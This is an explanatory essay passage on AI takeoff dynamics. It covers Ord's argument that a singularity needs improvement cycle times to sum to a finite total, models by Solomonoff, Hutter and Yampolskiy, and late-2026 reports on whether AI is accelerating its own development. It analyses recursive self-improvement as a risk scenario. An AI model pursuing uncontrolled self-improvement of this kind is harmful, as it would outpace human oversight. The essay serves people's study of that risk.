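Two systems with the same gain per cycle can grow at very different speeds. Yudkowsky gives the example of the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, where each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones. Its output doubled every two minutes, because some of the new neutrons appeared only after a delay. If the reaction had reached 1.0006 without those delayed neutrons, its output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

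Ord argues that takeoff models have neglected cycle time, the time it takes to design, build and train a new AI. The growth equation instead treats improvement as continuous. If every cycle takes at least a day, only finitely many can happen before any given date, so capability cannot become infinite by then, however much each cycle adds. Ord proves that a singularity requires the cycle times to add up to a finite total and the gains to add up to an infinite one.

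The system with gains of 1 + 1/n meets the second condition. If each of its cycles took half as long as the one before, it would reach a singularity even though each proportional gain was smaller than the last. The system with gains of 1 + 1/2ⁿ could never reach one, because its total speedup stays below 2.4.

A model by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff meets both conditions. In it, AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of computers, including the ones they run on. The next doubling therefore takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many take four years in total. In reality, some steps would stop getting shorter. Ord estimates that replacing the present method of printing computer chips takes decades and that improving the main stage of a model's training takes months. An AI can rewrite the program around a model in seconds, but repeating that step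 alone would soon stop helping.

Whether growth is technically singular may matter little to people living through it. Suppose the first cycle takes a year, the nth takes 1/n years, and each multiplies a capability A by 2^A. This process has no singularity, because the cycle times add up to infinity. But if A starts at 1, it becomes a 620-digit number in just over two years. If the nth cycle instead takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A, there is a singularity, but it arrives after about a century, and A is only about 3 after two years.

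Ord expects that a takeoff would probably begin at the speed of human research and accelerate as AI took over the work. Once improvement cycles could get no shorter, progress would become a fast but steady exponential, and then level off near some ceiling. Progress could also become dangerously fast without this acceleration, since a constant tenfold speedup would fit a decade of research into a year.

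### Where improvement would stop

The ceiling on a takeoff might be far below the best possible intelligence. Ord lists several ceilings that a takeoff could reach first, including the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data. Physics sets a more distant ceiling. Because nothing travels faster than light, the volume of space from which an expanding civilisation can draw matter grows at most with the cube of time, so its computing power cannot keep growing exponentially forever.

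Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, considers whether intelligence itself has a limit. On the scale he and Legg proposed, an uncomputable ideal agent called AIXI has the highest score, but computable agents can get closer and closer to that score. Hutter doubts that people are already near the top of this scale but cannot rule it out. He also thinks an explosion with fixed computing power is implausible, even if algorithms improve, whereas the growth equation allows one whenever λ is greater than β.

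The same progress can look bounded or unbounded depending on the scale used to measure it. Hutter imagines a chess program whose score rises steadily towards a maximum of 1. If we replace the score I with 1/(1 − I), scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 become 10, 100 and 1,000, and the maximum becomes infinity. Ord gives a similar example in which a system that succeeds at 99% of its tasks fails once in a hundred, while one that succeeds at all of them can work for an infinite time without failing. The infinite running time means only that the system has mastered those tasks, and it may still be poor at others.

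Yampolskiy proposes that all self-improving systems seeking superintelligence will end up with the same design. He argues that if intelligence has an upper limit, many systems will reach it, and each will then shorten its code to run faster until it finds the smallest program with that ability. He accepts that the designs would not converge if intelligence had no limit, if several equally short programs reached the maximum, or if the systems specialised in different environments.

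The theorems about program length and speed give further reasons for doubt. A shorter program is often slower, as universal search is, and a table of stored answers can make a program both longer and faster. A system optimizing for speed would therefore have no general reason to choose the shortest program. If it were searching for the shortest one, Chaitin's theorem implies that, beyond a modest length, it could not prove it had found it. Two systems could stop at different programs, each unable to tell whether a shorter one existed.

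### The evidence in late 2026

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speedup in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reported that the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate and that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. A month later, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that lab chief Koray Kavukcuoglu had described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities.

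The two statements can both be true. In Jones's model, research effort has to keep growing to keep progress steady, because ideas become harder to find. AI could therefore do a large share of the work without making progress accelerate. Kavukcuoglu was also using "self-improvement" in a broad sense, in which AI helps scientists design, train and debug its successors.

We also cannot infer the value of r from a steady rise in an index. Ord points out that chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the usual rating scale. On that scale, every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so the same progress is exponential when measured in odds.

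The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects much faster progress. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) reports unanimous agreement that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. It gives a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one lab's research. Such a speedup could be the start of an acceleration or a single increase to a new steady rate.

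The theorems of Blum, Rice, Chaitin and Gödel do not help decide between these possibilities, because they hold whether r is 0.8 or 1.2. Lower bounds can limit particular parts of an AI system, such as the exponent for matrix multiplication, but they do not give a date. Zenil's theorem does not apply to a lab that keeps testing its models on real tasks.

Ord's analysis is the most relevant, because it limits what either side can conclude from a few years of data. If a capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the next, growth would be faster than exponential, but if the pattern continued, the capability would be about e^(0.05t²) after t months, which never becomes infinite. Whether growth reaches a singularity depends on all future cycles, so early measurements can be evidence for or against a singularity but cannot establish or exclude one. Ord suggests requiring leading labs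 to report how long their cycles take, especially for the main stages of training, since a takeoff with a singularity would need those times to keep falling towards zero.
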